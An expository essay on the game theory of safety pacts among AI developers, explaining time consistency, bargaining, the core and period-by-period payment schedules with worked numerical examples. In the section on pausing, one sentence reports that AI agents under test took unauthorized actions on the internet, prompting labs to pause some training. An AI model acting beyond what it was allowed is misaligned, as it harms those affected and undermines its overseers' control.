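# Time consistency of safety agreements among AI developers

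## What AI developers might agree on, and why a later date matters

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and each has reason to fear that time spent on safety will let a rival pull ahead. They could ease that pressure by agreeing to test one another's models, pause training, or slow down together. Such an agreement, or pact, has to last for months or years while the parties' positions change. It is time-consistent if, at every later date, each party still does at least as well by staying in as by leaving.

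Two developers of about equal strength might agree today that each will test the other's latest model before either starts a new training run. If one of them is clearly ahead a year later, every round of tests delays the leader's next model and gives the other developer information about it. Does the leader still want the agreement? If both could have foreseen this, should they have written it differently, or not signed at all?

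OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached an agreement of this kind in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding draft under which each company would have probed the other's models for flaws and dangers without keeping the other's data. The draft covered only models already on sale, so it was much weaker than a promise to test before each training run. The companies got as far as contracts but then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

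Interest in pacts continues. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business all said that development needs to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). On another panel there, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also wished for more time but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

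*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms whose race can end in disaster. It opens with these remarks and takes them to describe a problem between firms. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, however, Amodei's doubt is only about "geopolitical adversaries". He adds that if the United States stopped selling them chips, only the competition between himself and Hassabis would remain, which he was "very confident" the two could work out. (Fudenberg and Koh and the report they cite, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, also credit Amodei with the words "I would prefer that", but the Forum's transcript and the one in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*, both give that line to Hassabis.) Amodei therefore took for granted that two developers could hold each other to a slowdown, and that assumption needs an argument.

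### Testing, pausing and pacing

Under shared safety testing, a developer lets its rivals, or a tester they all use, probe its model in every period, and waits for the result before it trains or releases anything further. The wait slows its work. Ehsan, writing for an investors' site, points out that the tester also learns where the model fails and can use the answers to its queries for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Testing adds legal risk too, because a developer that releases a model after a rival's written warning creates evidence against itself. In return, the others get some assurance that the next model on the market will not cause a disaster that hurts them all, and a second check on their own work. Ehsan judges that the drawbacks are immediate while the benefit is diffuse. That seems right for a leading developer, but one that is behind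 learns more from the tests than it gives away.

Six technology companies signed a looser accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December the six had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. None of these steps makes one company's next training run wait for another company's test, so the accord has little of the mutual dependence that makes a pact hard to keep.

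A pause is a halt in training or release until some stated condition is met, for example until a reliable test exists for a particular danger. In each period of the pause, a developer forgoes income from its next model while still paying for staff and for chips it cannot fully use. Its pause lets the others stop without being overtaken. Developers have also halted work without a pact. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes how both companies temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after AI agents under test took unauthorized actions on the internet. Neither company had any obligation to the other when it resumed. A joint pause would be harder to maintain, and probably harder the longer it lasted, because chips keep improving and research ideas accumulate, which increases the jump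 in capability available to the first developer to leave.

Pacing lets development continue, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. A developer that could double its models' performance on some agreed measure within a year might have to settle for half that gain, and the others can slow to the same rate without falling behind. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signers wanted Washington to back an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Pacing is the least burdensome of these pacts for a developer that would otherwise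 have to stop altogether, but it requires a measure of capability that everyone accepts, and checking that a training run is going at the permitted speed is much harder than checking that it has stopped.

### The game in a single period

We can model the conflict as a game between two developers, A and B, who for now meet for only one period. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back for safety or to race. A player's stage payoff is what it gains in a period, after costs. The payoffs here are in billions of dollars and invented for illustration. If both hold back, each earns 4. If both race, each earns 3, since they spend more and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 1.

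This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same goes for B, so both race and earn 3 each, although they would earn 4 each if both held back. Axios and Transformer both call the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether the name fits depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the example also includes a 30 percent chance that, if anyone races, a disaster wipes out everybody's payoff. A lone racer can now expect 3.5 (70 percent of 5), two racers 2.1 each, and a developer that holds back alone 0.7. A still does better to race if B races, but if B holds back, A does better to hold back too, because 4 is more than 3.5. The dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which each developer wants to do what the other does and the difficulty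 is being sure what that will be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a firm carries on whatever its rival does when the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, but when the risk is high it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Hassabis's "I think so" is compatible with either game, because in both, every developer does better if all hold back than if all race. The games differ in what a developer would do once it was certain that all the others had stopped, and an interview answer is weak evidence about that.

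### What changes when the game goes on

A pact covers many periods, perhaps one for each training run or each year. To compare a gain today with a later one, game theorists use a discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that earns 4 in each of three years values the stream at 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84. The risk of disaster discounts future income further, because a developer collects that income only if the industry still exists. Fudenberg and Koh model this by weighting firms' profit at each moment by both a discount rate and the probability that no disaster has happened so far. If the yearly chance of survival were 95 percent, the effective discount factor would fall from 0.9 to 0.855.

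A developer's continuation value at a given date is the discounted sum of its payoffs from that date onward. This value depends on what happens next, and its racing value is the continuation value if the pact has ended and everyone races. A developer that cares only about its own payoff stays in the pact as long as its continuation value if everyone keeps the pact is at least as large as its racing value.

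Both depend on the state, meaning the present facts that affect payoffs from now on. Here the most important fact is who leads and by how much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state consists of the two firms' technology levels, and a firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. If that is even roughly true of AI, a pact loses most of its safety value when the leading developer leaves, even if the others fully comply.

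In this example, A and B are equally advanced when they sign a three-year pact. We ignore secret breaches and assume that each sees at once if the other leaves, so if either leaves, both race. While the pact lasts, joint testing keeps their releases in step and each earns 4 a year. If they race while equally advanced, each earns 3 a year. At the end of the first year, luck puts one of them ahead, with even odds, and from then on a race would earn the leader 5 a year and the laggard 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

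| Position | Value of keeping the pact to the end | Racing value |
|---|---|---|
| Either developer at signing | 10.84 | 8.13 |
| The leader, one year later | 7.60 | 9.50 |
| The laggard, one year later | 7.60 | 1.90 |

(The 8.13 is the 3 that a developer earns by racing in the first year, plus 0.9 times the average of 9.50 and 1.90.)

At signing, the pact beats racing by the same margin for both developers, and an equal division between equal parties looks fair. A year later, one developer is ahead and does better by leaving, because its lead has improved its alternative to the pact. The laggard cannot keep the leader in by threatening to race, because the leader now prefers a race. Neither developer deceived the other, since both knew the odds and the payoffs from the start. Their preferences also stayed the same, with both discounting at 0.9 throughout. This differs from the time inconsistency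 of people who plan to save and then spend the money, because the weight those people put on the present has shifted.

The pact is still worth having at that point, because together the two would earn 15.20 by keeping it and 11.40 by racing. The laggard could give the leader 3 of its 7.60, leaving itself with 4.60 and the leader with 10.60, and both would be better off than in a race. The problem is how the pact divides the gains. The two might renegotiate, but the leader would then have the stronger bargaining position, and both would have to take that into account when they first signed.

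Under other terms, the laggard may be the one that wants to leave the agreement. If a pause freezes the ranking, the leader can keep selling the best model on the market for as long as the pause lasts, while the laggard can catch up only by breaking it.

Suppose instead that both developers know when they sign that A will be ahead after a year, because A has a large order of chips on the way. They can then take the lead into account when they divide the gains. A's racing value at signing is now 11.55 and B's is 4.71, so an equal share of the pact, 10.84, is no longer enough for A. The pact is worth 21.68 in total, which is 5.42 more than the two racing values combined, and A and B agree to split that gain evenly. This gives A 14.26 and B 7.42. Since each will earn 10.84 under the pact, B pays A the difference of 3.42 on the day they sign.

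A year later, A has the money. It expects 7.60 if it stays and 9.50 if it races, so it leaves. B has paid 3.42, earned 4 in the first year, and faces two years of racing from behind. B's total payoff, valued at the date of signing, is 2.29, less than half of what it would have had by racing from the first day. If B foresees this, it will not sign on those terms, even though both considered the division fair and the pact would have left both better off.

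## The time-consistency condition

B lost out in that last example because A received all its compensation on the first day, so a year later A had no remaining incentive to comply. Economists would call such a pact time-inconsistent, but they use the term for two different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### One planner or several parties

The older problem concerns a single decision-maker. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over several years and can revise the plan at any time. He showed that this person will generally abandon the plan even if nothing unexpected happens, because the weight people give to a pleasure may depend on how far off it is. In 1956, a person may weigh 1957 and 1958 almost equally because both are distant, but may give 1957 much more weight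 once it arrives. Only someone who discounts at a constant rate, so that each year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, has no reason to change the plan. Everyone else can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up, or choose at the start only among plans they will actually follow.

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes a related problem for governments that have stable aims and are not short-sighted. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. Once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build. The government could prevent this by promising not to protect the houses if people believed the promise, but they don't, because it would not want to keep the promise once the houses were built. Kydland and Prescott call a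 policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given what has already happened and given that the government will choose in the same way later. In the flood-plain case, the consistent policy is to protect the houses, which leads to the worse outcome of having both houses and levees.

The other problem is the one A and B ran into. Even if nobody changes their mind, at some later date what remains of one party's agreed share is less than it could get by leaving. Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, trace this observation to Haurie's *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976). A differential game is one in which the players' actions continuously change a shared state, such as the amount of pollution in a lake. Haurie applied the Nash bargaining solution to such games. This solution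 picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. He found that the outcome it picks at the start need not be the one it would pick later. According to the history in Petrosian (2018), *About the Looking Forward Approach in Cooperative Differential Games with Transferable Utility*, Leon Petrosyan then turned the requirement that the choice stay the same into a formal condition.

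Developers in a safety pact mainly face this second problem. Two companies whose positions will diverge need a division of the gains that will still suit both of them afterwards, whereas a company worried about its own future temptations needs a way to restrict its later choices.

The first problem can return if the parties discount the future at different rates. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games*, points out that the best plan for the group today may then not be the best tomorrow, even if every member is consistent. For example, suppose developer A's discount factor is 0.9 and developer B's is 0.5, and they must choose between a plan that pays B 10 next year and a plan that pays A 7 the year after. Today the first plan is worth 5 and the second 5.67, so the second has the higher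 joint value. A year from now the first will be worth 10 and the second 6.3, so the pair would reverse its decision even though neither developer's preferences had changed.

### The parts of the definition

Suppose that A and B sign a pact for three periods. Their discount rates are again equal, and here both are zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The figures, in billions, are invented, as before. Game theorists have mostly used this method for problems such as pollution control, the subject of *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (2025). Nobody appears to have published an application to AI developers, so the example is only an illustration.

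If both keep the pact, A earns 5, 5 and 6 in the three periods and B earns 3, 5 and 6. This is the cooperative path, which in the theory is the path with the largest possible joint payoff, here 30. Adding the payoffs makes sense only if they are transferable, meaning that they come in a common currency that one developer can give to the other.

The game that remains at the start of each period is called a subgame. The subgame at period 2 starts with the technology, chips and customers that A and B have after one period of the pact, and they can still earn 22 together by keeping to the pact. At period 3, they can still earn 12.

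The characteristic function gives the total payoff that each group of players (a coalition) can secure without the others. For all the players together, this is the joint payoff on the cooperative path. Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019), in *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, stress that the function's values depend on where the game starts, so each subgame has its own. With two developers, the only smaller coalitions are A alone and B alone, and for now we take each one's racing value as what it can secure. At the start of periods 1, 2 and 3, A's racing values are 12, 12 and 8, and B's are 10, 6 and 2. A's position improves during period 1, perhaps because a new data center opens, so its racing value is still 12 at the start of period 2 even though it has one fewer period in which to earn.

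An imputation is a division of the whole joint payoff that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. At signing, A must therefore get at least 12 and B at least 10, and the two shares must add up to 30. A's share can range from 12 to 20, with the rest going to B.

The developers need a rule for choosing among these. They could split the surplus equally, which for two players with transferable payoffs is the same as the Nash bargaining solution. They could use the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount it adds to a coalition when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the players might join. Or they could require only that the division lie in the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it can secure by itself. With two players, the Shapley value is also an equal split of the surplus, and every imputation is in the core.

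The pact brings in 30 and the racing values at signing add up to 22, so the surplus is 8. Splitting the surplus equally gives A a total of 16 and B a total of 14. They will earn exactly these amounts under the pact, so neither has to pay the other, and there seems to be nothing left to negotiate at signing.

### Petrosyan's condition and a weaker one

Petrosyan's condition is that, at every date on the cooperative path, what remains of the agreed division must be one the same rule would select in the subgame starting at that date. In *Time-consistency*, Petrosyan (2015) writes this as a sum in which what a player has received so far, plus the share the rule gives it in the current subgame, must equal the share agreed at the start. With discounting, all three amounts must be valued at the same date. If the rule allows a set of divisions, as the core does, what remains must belong to the set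 for the current subgame.

| Start of period | Left to A and B under the pact | Racing values of A and B | Equal split of the surplus, worked out afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 and 14 | 12 and 10 | 16 and 14 |
| 2 | 11 and 11 | 12 and 6 | 14 and 8 |
| 3 | 6 and 6 | 8 and 2 | 9 and 3 |

At period 2, A has received 5, and an equal split of the surplus would now give it another 14. Its total would be 19 instead of the agreed 16, so the pact fails the condition. More seriously, A would receive another 11 by staying in the pact and 12 by racing, so it leaves and finishes with 17. B finishes with 9, less than the 10 it would have had if both had raced from the beginning. If A had stayed for the second period, it would still do better by racing at period 3, receiving another 8 instead of 6.

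The division can go out of date even if nobody has yet received anything. In an example from Petrosyan's lecture, four players have 12 to divide at the end of a game with several steps. The total stays the same throughout, and only the players' alternatives change. At the first step, player 1 can secure 5 alone and the others can each secure nothing, so the Shapley value gives 6.75 to player 1 and 1.75 to each of the others. At the second step, player 2 can secure 5 alone and player 1 can secure nothing, so player 1's Shapley value drops below 2. By the last step, each player can secure 3, and the Shapley value gives each 3.

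Most of the classical rules for choosing a solution are time-inconsistent when players apply them to games over time, according to *The time-consistency problem in nonlinear dynamics* (1997), and Petrosian calls time consistency "very rare" in cooperative differential games. But the parties can often make a division time-consistent by changing when each of them gets its money.

A weaker condition requires only that, at every date, what remains of each party's share is at least its racing value. Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, call this dynamic individual rationality and note that others often call it time consistency. Zaccour's tutorial *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) lists more names, including sustainability, dynamic stability and acceptability. The everyday version of time consistency, in which each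 party does at least as well by staying as by leaving, is this weaker condition. Reserving the name "time consistency" for Petrosyan's condition is clearer. A division that meets Petrosyan's condition also meets the weaker one, because at each date the rule selects an imputation, and an imputation never gives a party less than its racing value.

At period 2 in the example, the weaker condition allows A to have anything from 12 to 16 of the remaining 22. Petrosyan's condition, with the equal-split rule, allows only 14. The weaker condition is enough to keep A in the pact if a breakdown would be final. If A has 13 to come, for example, it stays because racing to the end would bring only 12. But A may expect that B would want to talk again soon after a walkout, and that they would again split the surplus equally. A could then hope for almost 14 and might leave to get it. Marín-Solano notes more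 generally that a threat to end cooperation forever loses its credibility if the players can negotiate again, which he regards as common in real life. Two AI companies that compete in the same market year after year could certainly do so. Petrosyan's condition removes the temptation to leave, since A already has what it could expect from a new bargain.

Both conditions compare staying in the pact with a race that everyone knows has begun. A developer may gain more by secretly breaking the pact while the others keep it. Parilina and Zaccour treat stability against such secret deviations as a further requirement. Petrosyan and Zenkevich (2009), in *Principles of dynamic stability*, also combine time consistency with strategic stability, and add a third condition to protect players against irrational behavior by others.

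### When no division works

Now suppose that A's racing value at the start of period 2 is 17 instead of 12, and everything else stays the same. A and B can then get 17 + 6 = 23 in total by racing, but the pact can produce only another 22. No rule for sharing the 22 can satisfy both. If A receives the 17 it needs, B gets only 5 and leaves, since it can get 6 by racing. Money set aside in the first period would not really help, because the two could agree to end the pact, share out the fund and race, and both would be better off.

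The pact was not the best one available to the two developers. At signing, they could expect 30 to share, against 22 from an immediate race, but signing for one period and then racing would have earned them 8 in the first period and 23 afterwards, 31 in all. In the theory, the parties choose the path with the largest joint payoff. From any later point on that path, the rest of it is still the best way to continue, so it earns them at least as much as a race from that point. This is why Gromova and colleagues can state that the set of imputations is never empty.

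Developers could still find themselves in the hopeless case, for example because they did not foresee the jump in A's racing value, or because they signed for a reason that their earnings do not reflect. A pause could prevent harm that would fall mostly on the public, and so be well worth having even if it costs the developers more than they gain. No payment between A and B can sustain such a pact. Somebody else, most obviously a government, has to add at least 1 to the value of staying or take at least 1 from the value of racing. Unequal discount rates can lead to a similar result. Marín-Solano notes that when rates differ, joint payoffs may be lower under consistent cooperation than without any cooperation.

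A smaller surprise need not end the pact, but it can if the payments are fixed. Suppose the parties had arranged for A to have 14 left at period 2, as Petrosyan's condition requires, and A's racing value then turned out to be 15. A would leave, even though the two racing values, 15 for A and 6 for B, add up to only 21 and a different division of the 22 would have kept both developers in. Time consistency applies only to the planned path. Marín-Solano describes a stricter property, agreeability, under which every party must prefer the agreement in any position the game could reach, including unplanned ones. Agreeability would suit AI development better, since nobody can predict who will be ahead in two years, but it is much harder to achieve.

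Petrosian takes another approach to the same difficulty, using a model in which the players know the rules and payoffs only for a limited stretch ahead and receive new information at regular intervals. At each update, they work out a new cooperative path and a new division for the stretch they can now see, and follow them until the next update. For developers, this would amount to a pact with scheduled revisions. The overall division is time-consistent by construction, but the developers would not know it when they signed.

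### What a developer can secure alone

All these results depend on the racing values, which depend on what the other developer does after a breakdown. In the oldest version of the characteristic function, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the remaining players do everything they can to hold down the leaver's payoff, however much this lowers their own payoffs. The value is then the most that the leaver can guarantee itself. In another version, the remaining players pursue their own interests. With two developers, this means each chooses its best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. The racing values of 12, 12 and 8 for A and 10, 6 and 2 for B are payoffs from such an equilibrium.

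Suppose that A could secure only 11, 10 and 5 at the three dates if B set out to harm it, and that B could secure only 9, 5 and 1 if A did the same. The surplus at signing is now 10, and an equal split again gives A 16 and B 14. At period 2, A has 11 to come under the pact and can be sure of only 10 outside it. At period 3, the figures are 6 and 5. B also does better by staying at both dates. The pact therefore passes the weaker test at every date, with the same earnings as before. It still fails Petrosyan's test, because an equal split at period 2 would give A 13.5 rather than 11.

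The hostile assumption can only make a pact look more stable. In a Nash equilibrium, a player gets at least what it could guarantee itself in the worst case, and usually more. So if A and B use worst-case values to check their pact, they may approve one that A will in fact leave, because A does not expect B to ruin itself out of spite. Gromova and colleagues report this as the standard economic objection to the hostile version: outsiders are unlikely to have no aim except to hurt the coalition. The objection seems right for AI companies, which have investors to answer to and would need their own money for the race. (The hostile version has a mathematical advantage, which is that two coalitions can always secure at least as much together as apart. With some of the alternatives, this can fail.)

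Both developers also have a stake in which characteristic function they use. An equal split at period 2 gives B 8 with the Nash values and 8.5 with the hostile values. The gap could easily be much larger, and Parilina and Zaccour observe that the choice becomes "in itself a negotiation issue".

### Three or more developers

A third developer adds the danger that two of the three will leave together. Suppose that at some date A, B and C can still earn a total of 30 by keeping their pact, and that each could get 6 by racing alone. A and B could secure 22 by leaving and keeping a pact of their own, while either of them with C could secure only 14. An equal split of the surplus over racing alone gives each developer 10, so none wants to leave alone. But A and B would then have 20 between them, so they would gain 2 by leaving together.

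The Shapley value accounts for this. It gives A and B about 11.33 each and C 7.33. A and B now have 22.67 together and no longer gain by leaving, and C still gets more than its 6. This division is in the core at that date. For the pact to last, the developers would need a division that stays in the core at every later date, as the worth of each pair changes.

Sometimes the core is empty. If every pair could secure 22, then A and B would need at least 22 between them, as would A and C, and B and C. Adding these requirements counts each developer's share twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 33, but only 30 is available. However the 30 was divided, some pair could earn more by leaving, even though the three developers would then earn only 28 in total if the one left behind got its 6.

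How much a pair can secure depends on what the developer outside does. One of the simpler assumptions that Gromova and colleagues describe is that, after A and B leave, C does just what it would have done in a three-way race. They consider it more realistic, though harder to compute, that C responds to the new coalition. Petrosian's paper makes this second assumption, treating the coalition as a single player in a Nash equilibrium with everyone outside it. If C responds to the restraint of A and B by racing harder and taking their customers, their separate pact and their threat to form it are both worth less.

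The number of calculations also grows quickly. Five developers can form 31 coalitions, each of which must be valued in every period, and Parilina and Zaccour count 310 values for a game of ten periods. Rivals who guard their business plans would find it hard to agree on even a few of these values.

Lehrer and Scarsini (2018), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, look more closely at coalitions that can leave at any date. They call a sequence of divisions stable if no coalition could ever do better by leaving and playing on by itself. But a departing coalition may itself break up, so in what they call the credible core, a threat to leave counts only if the plan behind it is safe from further credible departures. They assume that a coalition that has left can split again but can never take anyone back. A and B's plan to leave C for their 22 must therefore be as safe from departures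 as the larger pact. If A would abandon B a year after the two had left C, B has little reason to leave with A, and the equal split of 10 each might hold after all.

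## Paying out the gains period by period

The three-year pact in which both developers knew A would be ahead after a year failed because B paid A the whole 3.42 at signing. Suppose B instead pays nothing in the first year and 2 in each of the two years in which A leads. With a discount factor of 0.9, those payments are worth 1.80 + 1.62 = 3.42 at signing, so each developer's total is still what they agreed on. After the first year, A can expect 6 a year by staying, worth 11.40, against 9.50 from racing. B can expect 3.80 by staying and 1.90 from racing. In the last year, A gets 6 by staying and 5 by racing, while B gets 2 by staying and 1 by racing, so neither leaves.

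The figure of 2 a year comes from the imputation distribution procedure (IDP), which Parilina and Zaccour credit to a 1979 paper by Leon Petrosyan and N. N. Danilov. An IDP is a schedule for paying out an agreed division period by period so that the division stays time-consistent.

### Deriving the payments

The parties first compute the characteristic function for the whole game and for every subgame on the cooperative path. They then apply their chosen rule, such as an equal split of the surplus, to each of these games. This gives party i a share ξ_i(t) of everything the parties will earn from period t onward. Finally, they set the payments β_i(t) so that, in every period t, the payments party i has yet to receive are worth ξ_i(t).

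This last requirement leaves no freedom in choosing the payments. At the start of period t, party i must have ξ_i(t) to come. One period later it must have ξ_i(t+1) to come, which is worth δ ξ_i(t+1) at date t if δ is the discount factor. The payment in period t has to make up the difference:

β_i(t) = ξ_i(t) − δ ξ_i(t+1)

In the last period there is no later share to subtract, so each party receives all of what remains to it.

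The three-period example has no discounting, so δ is 1. A's equal-split share is 16 at signing and 14 at period 2, so its first payment is 2. B's share falls from 14 to 8, so its first payment is 6.

| Period | A and B earn | A and B receive | Transfer | Still to come at the start | Racing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 2 and 6 | A gives B 3 | 16 and 14 | 12 and 10 |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | none | 14 and 8 | 12 and 6 |
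| 3 | 6 and 6 | 9 and 3 | B gives A 3 | 9 and 3 | 8 and 2 |

At every date, both developers now do better by staying in the agreement than by leaving. The advantage for each is 4 at signing, 2 at period 2 and 1 at period 3. At period 2, the transfers raise A's remaining payoff from 11 to 14.

The payments in each period add up to exactly what A and B earn in that period: 8, then 10, then 12. This holds for any IDP, because the shares at date t add up to V(t), the joint payoff from then on. The payments in period t therefore add up to V(t) − δV(t+1), which on the cooperative path equals the joint earnings of that period. As a group, the parties never need to save or borrow.

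Much of the literature uses continuous time, where money flows without a break. Over a very short time dt, party i receives β_i(t)dt, and its remaining share, discounted at a rate r, is worth (1 − r dt) ξ_i(t+dt). These two amounts must add up to ξ_i(t). Letting dt shrink to zero gives

β_i(t) = r ξ_i(t) − dξ_i(t)/dt

A bank balance works the same way. The term r ξ_i(t) is the interest on what the party has yet to receive. If the party withdraws only the interest, the balance stays constant. It must withdraw more than the interest if its share has to fall, and less if its share has to grow. The formula requires shares to change smoothly, but developers' positions jump when a new model or data center is ready, so the period-by-period version probably suits them better.

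### Why A pays first

Under an equal split, each party's share is its racing value plus half the surplus. Without discounting, its payment in each period is the racing value it loses plus half the fall in the surplus. In period 1, A's racing value stays at 12, B's drops from 10 to 6, and the surplus falls from 8 to 4. A receives 0 + 2 = 2 and B receives 4 + 2 = 6. The developer whose racing value stays steady pays the one whose racing value is falling.

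The 3 that A hands over in period 1 works like a bond, which A gets back in period 3 if the pact lasts that long. If A leaves in period 2, it forfeits the bond and finishes with 2 + 12 = 14 instead of 16.

One weakness is that B holds the money. At the end of period 3, B will have earned 6 and will owe A 3, and it would do better to keep the whole 6. Time consistency does not rule this out, because it takes for granted that everyone who stays also pays. A binding contract could close this gap, or A could deposit its 3 with an escrow agent, who would return the money in period 3 or give it to B if the pact ended early. A would then receive 2, 5 and 9 as before, while B would simply keep its own earnings of 3, 5 and 6. B would have no reason to wreck the pact for the deposit, since at period 2 it would have 11 to come by staying and 6 + 3 = 9 by racing. (Whether competition law allows rivals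 to pay each other for restraint is a separate matter.)

### When a payment is negative

If a party's share grows quickly enough from one date to the next, its payment for that period is negative. In Petrosyan's example, four players have 12 to divide but earn nothing until the end, so any early payment to one player must come from the others. At the first step, player 1 receives about 5.17, of which player 2 pays 3.67 and the other two pay 0.75 each. At the second step, player 3 pays 5, most of which goes to player 2. Each player gets one chance to leave with 5, but at that point staying is worth more: 6.75 for player 1, 5.42 for player 2, 7.50 for player 3 and 7.75 for player 4. These payments make cooperation by all four an equilibrium, which it would not be if each player simply received 3 at the end.

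Now suppose that the racing values of A and B at the start of period 2 are 17 and 3 instead of 12 and 6, and everything else stays the same. The two can still earn 22 by keeping the pact, so the surplus is 2 and an equal split gives A 18 and B 4. The schedule becomes:

| Period | A and B earn | A and B receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | −2 and 10 |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 |
| 3 | 6 and 6 | 9 and 3 |

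The totals are still 16 and 14, but in period 1 A must hand over all of its earnings plus another 2 from its reserves or a lender. A lender would take little risk, since from period 2 onward A will receive 18 if the pact holds and 17 if it fails. If A cannot raise the 2, this schedule is impossible. A needs at least 17 from period 2 onward to be no worse off than in a race. Its total is only 16, so it must bring in at least 1 from reserves or a lender in period 1.

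The developers could avoid this by agreeing on a different division when they sign. For example, A could receive nothing in period 1 and 17 afterwards, while B receives all 8 in period 1 and 5 afterwards. Neither would ever gain by racing, but B's total would be 13 to A's 17, less than an equal share, because A lacks cash.

For games in continuous time, Petrosyan's definition of an IDP allows only payments of zero or more. A schedule meets this requirement if no party's share ever rises along the cooperative path. He considers this very possible when all the players' earnings are positive. In the last example, A's share rises from 16 to 18, so the schedule fails the requirement.

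Petrosyan also describes a procedure, which he calls regularization, that makes the payment schedule part of the game. As long as everyone stays on the cooperative path, each player receives its scheduled payment instead of its own earnings. From the first departure onward, the ordinary payoffs apply again. The available actions, the cooperative path and the racing values do not change. In the example with the negative payment, A's payoff in period 1 changes from 5 to −2. Petrosyan proves that the regularized game has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and receives exactly the agreed total. (In continuous time the equilibrium is approximate, but the most anyone can gain by deviating can be made as small as one likes.) For A and B, regularizing the game would mean signing an enforceable contract that collects their earnings and pays them out on schedule. A would still need another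 source for the 2 it owes beyond its period 1 earnings.

The proof assumes that the other players turn hostile after one deviates, but A and B do not need this threat, because their schedule already gives each more than an ordinary race would. The assumption that players can see and react to each other's moves matters more. In the continuous version, they check on each other so often that a deviator gains almost nothing before the rest react. In the version with steps, they move one at a time and see every move.

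### Holding some of the money back

When players act at the same time and learn only afterwards what the others did, a deviator can collect a whole period's gain before anyone responds. Parilina and Zaccour note that an IDP generally does not prevent this, and they propose payment schemes that do, by letting the players save some of the joint earnings for later.

The calculation starts with the last period and works backward. At each date, each player's remaining payoff must be at least what it could get by racing, and at least what it could get by breaking the pact for one period while the others keep it. The scheme pays the minimum that meets both conditions and puts the rest in a fund. If the early savings cover the later payments, no player gains by deviating at any date.

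Parilina and Zaccour illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat four times, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, and a player that defects alone earns 15. In the last period, a defector has no future gains to lose, so a player will cooperate only if it receives at least 15, but cooperation earns each player only 10. One scheme pays each player 5.1 in each of the first three periods and everything in the fund, 28.2, in the fourth. The other holds back only what later payments require, and pays 10, 10, 5.5 and 15. The 4.5 withheld from each player in the third period grows to 5 with interest, which covers the gap in the fourth. Both schemes are worth the same to the players as receiving 10 every period. Competing developers would probably prefer the second, since the common fund would hold much less of their money.

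Saving works only if players gain enough from cooperation to cover what they need in the last period. In a second set of figures, cooperating players earn 12 each, defecting players 11 each and a lone defector 15. A player now needs an extra 3 in the last period, but can set aside less than 1 in each earlier one. With four periods or fewer, no discount factor makes the scheme possible, and with five, the discount factor must be at least 0.89. By the same arithmetic, developers in a short pact that is only slightly better than racing could not set aside enough to prevent defection in the last period.

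### Changing the rule partway through

An IDP follows one rule for the life of the pact. But a new chief executive at A might accept the pact in principle and still ask for a different division of the remaining gains. Strong time consistency protects the parties against such a switch. Petrosyan's definition requires the payments so far plus any acceptable division of the rest to add up to a division that was acceptable at the start.

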